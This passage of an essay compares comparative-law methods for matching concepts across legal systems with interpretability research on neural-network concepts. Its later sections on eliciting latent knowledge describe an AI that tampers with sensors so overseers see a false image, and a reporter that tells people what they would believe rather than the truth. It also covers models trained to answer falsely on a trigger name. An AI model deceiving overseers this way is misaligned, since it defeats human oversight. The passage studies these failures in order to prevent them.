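A model's behaviour is better evidence that it has a category than that it lacks one. A model that repeats a user's mistake may have no category for the correct answer, or it may have one that does not affect what it writes. Poor performance should therefore count as evidence of absence only if the search of the activations has also found no counterpart.

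Researchers could test these conditions on Othello-GPT, though nobody appears to have done so. One version of the model was trained on championship games and another on random legal moves. Predicting random legal moves doesn't require distinguishing good moves from bad ones, so the second version may lack any counterpart to the concept of a strong move. Researchers could train the same kind of linear probe on both versions, using an Othello program's ratings as labels. If the probe succeeded on the championship version and failed on the random one, the probe itself would be an unlikely cause of the failure.

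Researchers would also need a baseline. Good Othello players often try to leave their opponent few legal moves, and the random version keeps track of legal moves. A probe might therefore predict a move's rating fairly well from the number of replies the move allows. The baseline would be the score achievable from that number alone, and only a higher score would suggest that the random version distinguishes strong moves from weak ones. If the probe did not beat the baseline, and the network's choice among legal moves was unrelated to their strength, researchers could reasonably record the counterpart as absent from that version at the layers they had searched.

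## Describing a category that has no existing name

Sometimes researchers find an internal category that affects a network's behaviour but matches no human concept. They still have to name it, and the name will shape what people expect of it. Comparative lawyers have the same difficulty when they describe a foreign institution to readers whose own law has nothing like it.

### Four ways to name a foreign institution

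A lawyer writing about the mahr could choose among these options:

| Option | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the foreign word | "Mahr" | Brings in no associations from the reader's own law | Tells a newcomer nothing |
| Use the nearest home term with a warning | "Dower, though the rules differ" | Readers understand it quickly | Readers may forget the warning |
| Paraphrase | "Property that a husband promises his wife when they marry" | Can be accurate | Too long to repeat or combine with other terms |
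| Coin a neutral term | "Promised marital payment" | Can cover similar institutions in several legal systems | Somebody has to define it and keep its meaning stable |

Lawyers can also combine these options. The German Federal Court of Justice calls the mahr a *Brautgabe*, or bridal gift, and adds that it comes from the Islamic legal tradition. This helps, but "gift" is still misleading when the husband gives the mahr in exchange for the right to divorce unilaterally.

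### A vocabulary between legal systems

According to Michaels, Zweigert wanted comparatists to finish their work by building a system with its own "special syntax and vocabulary". The sale of Anna's piano shows why they might need new terms. In practice, who owns the piano depends on who disputes Ben's claim, but French and German lawyers both ask the question as if it could have only one answer. Terms such as "owner against the seller" and "owner against third parties" would make this clear, and neither legal system would have to give up its own idea of ownership.

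Michaels concedes that such a system is as formal as the national doctrines that functionalists wanted to escape. But comparatists who ask whether two institutions address a similar problem already rely on a system of relations, and Zweigert's proposal only makes it explicit. Michaels's warning against treating the three ownership rules as more real than national law applies to any such system, because all of them are constructions. Such a system is worth using if it helps people understand and criticise the legal systems they compare.

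European Union law uses a vocabulary of this kind every day. When a European rule uses a term without referring to national law, the Court of Justice normally gives it an *autonomous* meaning, which is the same in every member state and depends on the rule's context and purpose. In *Lawrie-Blum* (1986), a German state had refused to admit a British woman to its teacher training because trainee teachers were civil servants and had to be German. The court held that, whatever her status in German law, she was a "worker" with the right to free movement because she provided services for a time, under another's direction and for pay.

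The court treated "contract" similarly in *Handte* (1992). French law let the final buyer of a product sue its manufacturer in contract, even though the two had never dealt with each other. The court held that such a claim was not a contractual matter under the European rules on which country's courts may hear a case, because the manufacturer had not freely assumed an obligation towards the buyer.

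These terms are familiar words with new meanings, so a national judge can easily read the old definitions back into them. They also support Michaels's warning. In *Martínez Sala* (1998), the court said that European law has no single definition of "worker", because the meaning varies with the area of law. The court had built a category for free movement rather than discovered what a worker really is, and it needed different categories in other areas of law.

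### Brand's purpose-built concepts

Brand also wants neutral terms but argues against basing them on function, because an institution's function depends on its context. In Brand's method, the comparatist starts with a factual situation, asks which institutions address it in one legal system, and then breaks these institutions down into their structure and legal consequences. After repeating this for other systems, the comparatist builds a concept from the properties that the institutions share.

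The order matters because a concept designed in advance may fit nothing. The political scientist Theodore Becker defined a court by seven characteristics, and a later scholar found hardly any real court with all seven. Brand also requires that the concept have an unambiguous name, independent of any country's terminology, and that evidence could show it to be badly constructed.

Brand's example is "second-tier protection", a set of rights for minor technical inventions that may not qualify for a patent. Three properties define it:

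1. The requirements are less strict than for a patent, because the invention can be less inventive.
2. The protection is shorter.
3. No official examines the substance of the invention before granting the right.

Members can have these properties to different degrees. Denmark and Ireland compare an invention with what is known worldwide, while Spain compares it only with what is known in Spain, yet all three countries' rights belong to the category. A six-month grace period for inventors who have already published their invention is common enough to suggest membership but not to define it. A limit on the number of claims, found only in Australia, is not part of the definition.

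Earlier comparatists counted Britain's unregistered design right as a functional equivalent. Brand excludes it because its owner must prove that a competitor copied the design, whereas second-tier protection applies even without copying. A functionalist could reply that a British manufacturer still gets some protection for a minor improvement. The two methods suit different questions, and Brand's is better at showing what an institution could do, including uses that some countries have never tried, such as protecting software, which Austria does with its second-tier right.

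The new concept is less neutral than its name because its definition repeatedly refers to patents, so it makes sense only to someone who knows patent law. Its boundary is also uncertain. Brand first classifies the French utility certificate as an alternative kind of patent, since it requires the same inventiveness, but later says it partly fits both concepts.

For a network, following Brand's approach, researchers would record which inputs activate a feature and what changes when they alter it before proposing what the feature is for. This would make it harder to invent a function that suits the evidence. They could then add the function as a separate claim, much as Brand allows functional analysis at a later stage to explain why institutions differ.

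### Concept frustration

Brand's procedure requires an institution to start from. But people can also detect a missing concept when the concepts they already have don't relate to each other as expected. For example, "Anna owns the piano" and "Ben owns the piano" seem incompatible until someone specifies *against whom* each person's ownership holds.

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two familiar concepts appear to contradict each other.

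Their measure compares three models trained on the same activations. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a set of human concepts and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. It provides a direction *q* for each known concept. A sparse autoencoder provides a direction *d* for each of its features, which may or may not have names. An ordinary classifier, free to use any information in the activations, shows which directions matter for the task. The similarity between a concept and a feature is

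*S*(*q*, *d*) = *q*ᵀ*Fd* / (√(*q*ᵀ*Fq*) √(*d*ᵀ*Fd*))

This has the same form as the Mahalanobis cosine that Ying and colleagues used for truth probes, but *F* weights directions by their effect on the classifier's prediction. *F* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ over activations where the classifier is unsure, where *p* is the predicted probability and *g* describes how the classifier's raw score changes with the activation. The average is needed because only one direction counts at a single activation, so every similarity would be 1 or −1 and no conflict could appear.

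Two known concepts are *frustrated* by a feature if the sign of their similarity to each other differs from the sign of the product of their similarities to the feature. Suppose two concepts have a similarity of −0.2, so they tend to oppose each other, and their similarities to a feature are 0.6 and 0.5. The product is 0.3, which is positive, so the three conflict. The pair's frustration score is the largest absolute value of this product among all the features that conflict with the pair. The conflict in this example goes against the expectation that two opposed concepts will not rise together, but it is not a logical contradiction, since all three directions can exist in the same network.

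Parisini and colleagues first simulated a search for treasure on a flat Earth and a round one, 50 times each. Frustration was higher on the round Earth (*p* = 0.0054). An ordinary cosine, which does not take the task into account, did not differ significantly between the two (*p* = 0.118).

They then generated 600 matched data sets, controlling how a hidden concept related to the known ones. The bottleneck model was less accurate when the hidden concept worked against the relations among the known concepts than when it reinforced them. It also estimated the known concepts less accurately and distorted the relations among them. The unrestricted classifier did about equally well in both cases, so the task was no harder.

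They also derived a formula for the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the known concepts alone:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √((*K* + 2*C* + *R*) / *U*)

Here *K* is the useful signal in the known concepts, *R* is the part of the hidden concept's signal that can be recovered from them, and *U* is the unrecoverable part plus noise. *C* is positive if the recovered signal supports the known one and negative if it opposes it. With invented values of *K* = 4, *R* = 1 and *U* = 3, changing only *C* from 1 to −1 lowers the best accuracy from 82% to 75%.

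Two tests used real data. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and the intensity of the sentiment as the withheld one. The other was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the withheld one. In both tasks, adding the withheld concept lowered the frustration between the two known concepts. The model had changed how it represented the known concepts, and they now conflicted less with the same autoencoder features. Someone who learns about intensity may likewise change their view of how positive and negative sentiment are related.

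The evidence from real data is thin. Each comparison used ten splits of one data set and only just reached significance (*p* = 0.0488). Parisini and colleagues also knew the missing concept in advance, so they have not shown that the measure can lead people to a concept nobody has. Because the score reflects only the worst conflict among many features, some frustration will probably appear by chance, and a single score means little without others to compare it with. The method can at best point to a feature that deserves investigation, and someone still has to work out what the feature represents and name it.

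### New words for a model's categories

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should coin words for such categories, partly to avoid confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its category something like *sentiment*ₘ, with the *m* for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet described.

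They also think a word enforces a useful level of detail. People stop using words that are too specific to apply often, and a word that applies to everything tells them nothing. They argue that a new word is better than a long description in existing words because short words can combine. English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", which would be awkward if they had to describe a house each time.

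Hewitt and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines have different concepts. They expect the difference to grow once machines surpass people, because people cannot yet explain how to do things they cannot do themselves. Some other researchers expect it to shrink as models improve.

In one experiment, they tried to learn a word from Google's Gemma model. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained a new word, *good*ₘ, to produce the kind of answer that Gemma scored highest. When asked for "extremely *good*ₘ" answers, Gemma wrote ones that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not *good*ₘ" answers. In their example of an "extremely not *good*ₘ" answer, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu on safety grounds. The word worked with "not" even though its training never included negation.

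A larger follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), explains the training in more detail. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers added a new word with its own embedding and put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They adjusted only this embedding until the model gave the kind of answer they wanted. Because they left the rest of the model unchanged, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

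They then asked the model what the word meant, a step they call *self-verbalization*. To check the reply, they used *plug-in evaluation*, which replaces the new word with the model's description and measures whether the answers change in the same way. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples that the word or description closes:

| Intended behaviour | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
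|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven behaviours | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The columns resemble three of the lawyers' options: a coined term, a paraphrase and the nearest familiar word. On average, the paraphrase lost a little and the familiar word lost more than half.

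But a high plug-in score does not guarantee a correct description. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, and it included instructions to reply with a random word or string of characters. Those instructions do produce bad answers, but the researchers had trained the word on answers that were merely incorrect.

Another weakness of the synonyms is that they probably reflect some of the meaning of the word that training started from, even though the new word now controls something else. Training had to start from the embedding of an existing word, and for several behaviours that word was "single". The synonyms for the word trained to produce "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For short answers, training started from "accurate", and the synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Repeating the training from several unrelated words would show which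 parts of a description depend on the starting word.

Some synonyms worked for models but would puzzle people. Hewitt and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. In an informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

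Most of these behaviours already had names, which made it possible to check the descriptions. The closest to an unnamed category was answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with a new word for them, and 28% of the time when given examples in the prompt instead. When the answers also had to be short and contain more numbers, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined measure and the examples scored 0.39. For short answers alone, the examples did better, at 92% against 74%. Coining a word seems most useful when a few examples do not make the category clear.

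### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a test in which people have to learn a machine's category. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players do not have.

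AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected continuations. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁ keeps the direction simple. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

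Most of the resulting directions were of little use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first tested *teachability* by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, using a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They kept the concept only if this training improved performance on new examples more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested *novelty* by trying to reconstruct each direction from activations on AlphaZero's games and, separately, from activations on human games. They kept the direction only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

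Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
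| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

One puzzle shows why a familiar name would have been misleading. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move made it possible to sacrifice the queen several moves later for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, that sacrifice would have lost the game. The familiar name, "provoking a weakness", describes the first step but leaves out the rest of the plan. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

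*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who failed to apply a concept that involved gaining space while behind in material. He found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but after the training he rejected its move in another because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. A player can choose the same move for different reasons, so solving a puzzle does not prove that the player has the concept.

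The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so the participants may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with such experienced players. The test on an earlier version of AlphaZero did include this control, so the evidence that a network can learn the specific concepts is stronger than the evidence that people can.

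### Tests for a new term

A good term should help people recognise new cases and predict what the model will do. A term can change a model's answers as intended and still mislead a person, as "lack" would. People can also learn without a term, as the grandmasters did when they learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues also showed that strengthening a concept's direction helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, but they did this with known human themes. The same test on the new concepts would show whether the directions taught to the grandmasters influence AlphaZero's play.

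A term should also keep its meaning when a familiar word with a similar meaning is available. This can be tested with cases that fit one but not the other. The trainee teacher was such a case for the European term "worker", because a judge who had reverted to the German categories would have seen only a civil servant.

Researchers could run a similar test on the sentiment neuron. They would first collect texts on which its activity disagrees with human judgements of sentiment. One group of people would learn an invented word from texts that activate the neuron. A second group would see the same texts labelled "sentiment", with a warning that the category is slightly different, and a third would see that label without the warning. All three would then predict the neuron's activity on new texts. If the invented word helps, the first group should do better than the others on texts where the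 neuron and human judgement disagree. The researchers should repeat the test a month later, when people may have forgotten the warning or begun to treat the invented word as another name for sentiment.

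## Relying on a match in cases that were not tested

People establish a match on cases they can check and then rely on it in cases they have not checked. A lawyer who knows that German and English courts reach the same result in thirty situations may rely on that match to advise a client about a thirty-first. A company may run a deception probe on conversations that nobody will read. The match can fail if the new case differs from the tested ones, or if the legal system or the network has changed since the test.

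### Good faith in British consumer law

A European directive of 1993 brought good faith, a concept that British courts had rejected, into British consumer law. The directive treats a term in a consumer contract as unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it tilts the parties' rights and duties heavily against the consumer. Britain adopted this wording in regulations in 1994, only two years after the House of Lords had described a duty to negotiate in good faith as "unworkable in practice".

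Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, expected the new wording to create new differences between the countries it was meant to bring together, even though English courts already reached many of the same results as German ones through narrower rules.

Functionalists assume that industrial countries face the same problems and find equivalent solutions. Teubner denies that the problems are the same. In Germany, banks financed companies for the long term, employees had considerable autonomy, and firms cooperated through lasting networks and business associations. These arrangements depended on trust, which people can abuse. German courts supported the arrangements by using the doctrine of good faith to impose duties of loyalty, information and cooperation, and to adapt contracts when circumstances changed.

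British companies worked with shorter-term finance, stronger managers, weaker unions and more competition than German companies did. Teubner thought German duties of cooperation would have little to support there. The greater danger in Britain was that a powerful party would abuse its position, so he expected good faith to become a limit on private power.

Standard terms show how this could lead to opposite decisions. German trade associations often drafted terms for a whole industry, and German courts applied the same good faith rules to these as to terms written by a single firm. By contrast, Teubner notes that in a British case about defective seeds, the House of Lords treated the whole trade's use of similar clauses as a point against a clause limiting the seller's liability. Courts in both countries police unfair terms, but a lawyer who relied on that match could wrongly predict how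 they would treat an industry-wide clause.

### Can a rule move between legal systems?

Teubner was also responding to a dispute about *legal transplants*, rules that one country takes from another. The legal historian Alan Watson argued that borrowing is the main source of legal change, because lawyers need authority for their arguments and so prefer an existing foreign rule to an invented one. He cited many examples of rules that moved between very different societies, and concluded that law develops largely independently of social and economic conditions.

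Legrand argued that legal transplants are impossible because a rule consists of its meaning as well as its words. Lawyers in the receiving country will read the words through their own legal culture, so the rule changes even if the text stays the same.

Teubner accepts part of each argument. Watson's examples show that transfers happen, often quickly and smoothly, which Legrand has trouble explaining. But a country usually borrows a rule in response to outside pressure, and Watson pays too little attention to that pressure. Legrand treats each legal culture as a whole, which makes it hard to analyse how any particular rule depends on its surroundings.

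Otto Kahn-Freund thought that some legal institutions move between countries almost as easily as a carburettor moves between engines, while others depend on the political system around them. Teubner builds on this distinction, adding that a rule may depend on one part of society and hardly at all on the rest. For example, a rule of contract law might have few ties to politics but close ties to how firms raise money.

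Where the ties are close, Teubner calls an imported rule an *irritant*. Lawyers reinterpret it to fit their other rules, while businesses react to it based on costs and profits. Their reactions lead to new disputes, which change the rule again, until the law and business practice both stabilize. The result differs from both the foreign rule and the old domestic law.

Teubner's account is more useful for prediction than either extreme. Legrand's view implies that no match supports a prediction about an imported rule, while Watson's implies that the rule's surroundings hardly matter. Teubner's implies that a prediction is riskier the more closely the rule depends on things that differ between the two countries. But he offers no way to measure that dependence, and his general claim that an imported rule will change its meaning is hard to refute, though his specific predictions about Britain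 are easier to check.

### What English courts made of good faith

German scholars had organised good faith into a system of functions and sub-rules. Hesselink explains that they sort decisions into groups of typical cases to make future decisions more predictable. Teubner predicted that English judges would instead reason from particular kinds of relationship, such as landlord and tenant, without building such a system.

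The House of Lords interpreted the consumer rules in *Director General of Fair Trading v First National Bank Plc* (Bingham, Steyn and colleagues, 2001). The bank's loan agreements let it charge interest even after a court had ordered the borrower to repay. The bank argued that this term was part of the price and so exempt from the fairness test. According to Law Gazette's *Chancery law*, the judges unanimously disagreed, and Lord Bingham defined good faith as "fair and open dealing". According to vLex's *Fair Dealing in UK Law*, openness requires clear terms without hidden traps, and fair dealing forbids a supplier to exploit a consumer's need, inexperience or weak bargaining position, even unconsciously. The judges found that the bank's term met this standard.

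The directive did not cover contracts between businesses, but good faith spread to them too. In *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited*, a dispute between two companies over a licence to sell fragrances, Leggatt (2013) mentioned the consumer regulations among the ways good faith had already entered English law. He held that the contract contained an unwritten duty of good faith, which required honesty and ruled out conduct that reasonable and honest people would find commercially unacceptable. He thought such terms particularly suited to *relational contracts*, which depend on close communication, cooperation and trust.

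*Good Faith; Bad Law?* (Butler, 2026) and *Another blow to the “relational contract”* (4 Pump Court, 2026) describe what followed. Butler and 4 Pump Court both had a stake in the outcome, since Butler represented the driving school in *Ellis* and barristers from 4 Pump Court represented Virgin Media.

| Case | Relationship | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *D&G Cars* (2015) | Police authority and vehicle recovery firm | The firm owed a duty of good faith and broke it by adding a recovered vehicle to its own fleet |
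| *Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018) | Partners in a joint venture | One partner broke the duty by secretly negotiating to sell his shares |
| *Bates v Post Office* (2019) | Post Office and subpostmasters | The contract was relational; the judge listed nine factors for recognising such contracts |
| *Candey v Bosheh* (2022) | Solicitors and their client | No duty of good faith |
| *Ellis v Benson* (2025) | Driving school and its franchisees | The school owed the duty, and its managing director's overbearing conduct broke it |
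| *Svella v Virgin Media* (2026) | Virgin Media and a contractor building its networks | No duty of good faith |

Teubner was largely right about style. In 2021, the Supreme Court repeated that English law has no general principle of good faith in contracting and relies on "piecemeal solutions". Judges also became wary of the nine factors. In *Svella*, the judge used them only as a "sense check" and asked whether the contract had a gap that made a duty of good faith necessary. Solicitors Journal's *Svella Connect v Virgin Media* describes the ruling as reining in such duties.

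The evidence is mixed on Teubner's other prediction, that good faith would limit private power more than it would require cooperation. The Post Office and the driving school were both the stronger party, which fits the prediction. In *Ellis and ors v Benson* (Freedman, 2025), twenty driving instructors accused the managing director of creating an abusive and intimidating environment. But relational contracts involve expectations of loyalty and cooperation, which resemble the German duties that Teubner thought would not take root. None of these cases tests his explanation that the difference comes from the two economies.

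The law could still change. Butler reports that the Court of Appeal has given the driving school permission to appeal, and Younesi (2026) argues in *Beyond Relational Contracts* for a duty of good faith in all commercial contracts. For now, a German lawyer who searched English law for "good faith" would find plenty of material, unlike in 1990. The shared name makes it easier to assume, wrongly, that an ordinary commercial contract carries the duty, and the lawyer might then advise the client badly.

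### *White v Jones* and the choice between equivalents

A court can also look abroad when its own law has no satisfactory answer. In *White v Jones* (1995), a man who had cut his two daughters out of his will made peace with them and asked his solicitors for a new will that left each of them £9,000. The solicitors delayed, and he died two months later with the old will still in force. The daughters had lost £18,000 but could not sue for breach of contract, because the solicitors' contract was with their father. His estate could have sued on that contract, but it had lost nothing.

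Lord Goff, who gave the leading speech in the House of Lords, considered how German courts handle such cases. They can treat the daughters as protected by their father's contract, under the doctrine of *contract with protective effect for third parties*. German lawyers developed this partly because German tort law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. In English law the difficulty lay instead in contract, which normally let only the parties sue, while tort had allowed some claims for financial loss since the 1960s.

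The House of Lords gave the daughters a claim in tort by three votes to two. Lord Goff had found the German approach attractive, but adopting it would have meant departing from basic rules of English contract law. He did borrow one feature of a contractual claim by making the daughters' claim subject to any limit on liability in the father's contract. Lord Keith dissented because he thought the claim would in substance give the daughters the benefit of a contract they were not party to.

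The functional comparison identified a possible solution and showed that lawyers in another legal system had thought the problem worth solving. It could not show whether the solution would fit English law, because that depended on the rules about who can sue on a contract, which the comparison did not cover. Even the English judges disagreed about the result.

The comparison also could not show which solution was better. If the German contract claim and the English tort claim compensate the daughters equally well, ranking them requires another standard, such as cost, speed or the number of existing rules that would have to change. The last standard favours contract in Germany and tort in England. Real institutions often solve a problem to different degrees. A comparatist who can measure the difference may rank them by it, but they are then only approximately equivalent.

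The same applies to two probes that both separate every lie from every honest answer in a test set. The test gives no reason to prefer one over the other, even if they would disagree about a conversation unlike those in the set.

### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a situation in which choosing the wrong one of two such equivalents could be disastrous. They wrote the paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation.

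An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One component, the *predictor*, takes the start of a camera recording and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches many plans and carries out one whose predicted recording looks good to people.

A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond while a convincing picture of it stays in front of the camera. People would approve this plan because its predicted recording looks perfect. To predict the recording accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a more capable system could find a way to tamper with those too.

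They propose adding a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

- A *translator* works out from the predictor's internal state whether the diamond is there.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the recording would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

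| What happens | What people conclude | Translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect image | It is there | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels. The reporters give the same answers there, so any training score based on the answers alone is the same for both, however many examples of those kinds are added. If people also misjudge one case in a hundred in a predictable way, the translator will disagree with 1% of the labels while a perfect human simulator will match them all, and training would favour the wrong reporter.

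Both reporters match the human concept "the diamond is there" in every case that people can check. They give different answers in some cases that people cannot check, which is where people need the reporter most.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the training fails. This includes how the predictor works and how people label the data.
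3. The breaker also describes a bad reporter that the training could produce in that world. It must do well in training and give false answers about hidden tampering.
4. The builder changes the proposal, and the game continues until the breaker can no longer find a counterexample.

The counterexample must be plausible, but it need not be likely. They exclude a reporter that answers correctly except when the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because ordinary methods for discouraging needless complexity would probably prevent it.

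In their main test case, the predictor and people each reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which variables depend on which. People's variables include the diamond and the thief. The predictor's might include the voltage on a particular wire. The translator has to connect the two sets, which is the problem of ontology identification. The human simulator can avoid this problem by reconstructing how people would reason with their own variables.

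One proposed fix is to penalise complicated reporters during training. A human simulator must contain a large model of how people interpret recordings. If translation is simpler, the penalty will favour the translator.

The breaker responds with a predictor that represents the world very differently from the way we do. As an invented example, suppose a model of human judgement takes 100 units of complexity. Translating from a simple predictor might take 40, so the penalty favours translation, as intended. Translating from a more capable predictor with stranger variables might take 400, while the human simulator still needs about 100 because people have not changed. The penalty now favours the human simulator. The fix could therefore succeed in early tests and fail as the predictor improves.

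In the game, a single counterexample rules out a proposal even if the proposal would nearly always work, so the game does not show how likely any failure is. Christiano and colleagues accept this limitation because they want methods that do not depend on how future systems turn out. They also find simple worst cases easier to reason about than realistic networks. A company choosing a monitor today would also need evidence about which failures are likely.

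### Work since the report

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. ARC held a contest early that year, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It published the main ideas with possible counterexamples.

Later in 2022, Christiano described a different approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Researchers would take cases they trust and find an explanation of how the predictor's internal computation leads it to predict a picture of a diamond. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case. A picture caused by tampering should need a different explanation. Researchers could therefore detect that a case was unlike the tested ones without translating everything the predictor represents. The difficulty is defining "the same explanation" precisely,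 and ARC devoted much of its later work to a mathematical theory of such explanations.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the input, then tried to read the correct answer from the activations. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes.

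This is encouraging, because a probe that had learned only to predict the model's false answers would have failed. But Mallen and colleagues knew the answers to the hard questions and had deliberately trained the models to make the errors. The experiment covers going from easy questions to harder ones that people can still check, but it cannot cover going to questions that nobody can check.

### Matched concepts after each stage of training

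A match can also fail because the network itself has changed. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, compared four versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, from successive stages of a training process called Tulu 3:

- the base model;
- a version trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT);
- a version then trained on which of two answers people or models prefer (direct preference optimisation, or DPO);
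- the final version, rewarded for answers that a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

They ran the same text from Wikipedia through each version and grouped the activations for individual words and word fragments, or *tokens*, into clusters. Each token could belong to a cluster to some degree or to none. For every pair of tokens, they then asked whether two versions of the model agreed about how closely the pair belonged together:

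alignment = 1 − average of |*s*_P(*i*, *j*) − *s*_Q(*i*, *j*)|

Here *s*_P(*i*, *j*) measures how similar the cluster memberships of tokens *i* and *j* are in version P, and *s*_Q does the same for version Q. A score of 1 means each pair of tokens has the same similarity in P as in Q.

Alignment stayed above 0.8 at all stages. The largest change came between the base model and SFT. The DPO and final versions were closest, at about 0.85 to 0.86 in most layers. In most comparisons, alignment fell between layers 14 and 15, stayed low until about layer 22, recovered, and then fell sharply at the last layer. A probe at layer 15 may therefore need retesting more urgently than one at layer 10.

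A score above 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the concepts survived. Two models that sort tokens at random into 50 equal groups will agree on whether two tokens belong together for about 96% of pairs, because nearly all pairs are in different groups in both models (0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96). This figure does not apply directly here, because partial membership and unclustered tokens change it. Specht and colleagues find lower scores between different model families, which shows that the measure can detect larger differences, but the score for unrelated clusters of the same sizes would be a clearer baseline.

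They also matched individual clusters. At layer 14, the clusters for month names in the SFT and DPO versions matched well, as did those for prepositions and conjunctions. At layer 15, more clusters had no match, and one of the best-scoring pairs joined "name beginnings" with "equality symbols". A language model wrote these labels, so one of them may be wrong.

The matching rule itself may also be to blame. It charges 0.0025 for leaving a cluster unmatched and otherwise charges for differences between the paired clusters. By the published formula, if membership is all or nothing, two clusters of 50 tokens with no token in common cost only about 0.001:

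2 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.001

The rule can therefore pair unrelated small clusters, so matches between individual clusters are weaker evidence than the general pattern of change across stages and layers.

The concepts in the published examples are mostly features of language and text, such as past-tense verbs and section breaks. Average alignment can be high even when one concept that matters for safety has changed a lot. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, for example, post-training moved sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood. A developer who wants to keep using a deception probe needs to retest it, even if average alignment is high.

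### Probes in persona coordinates

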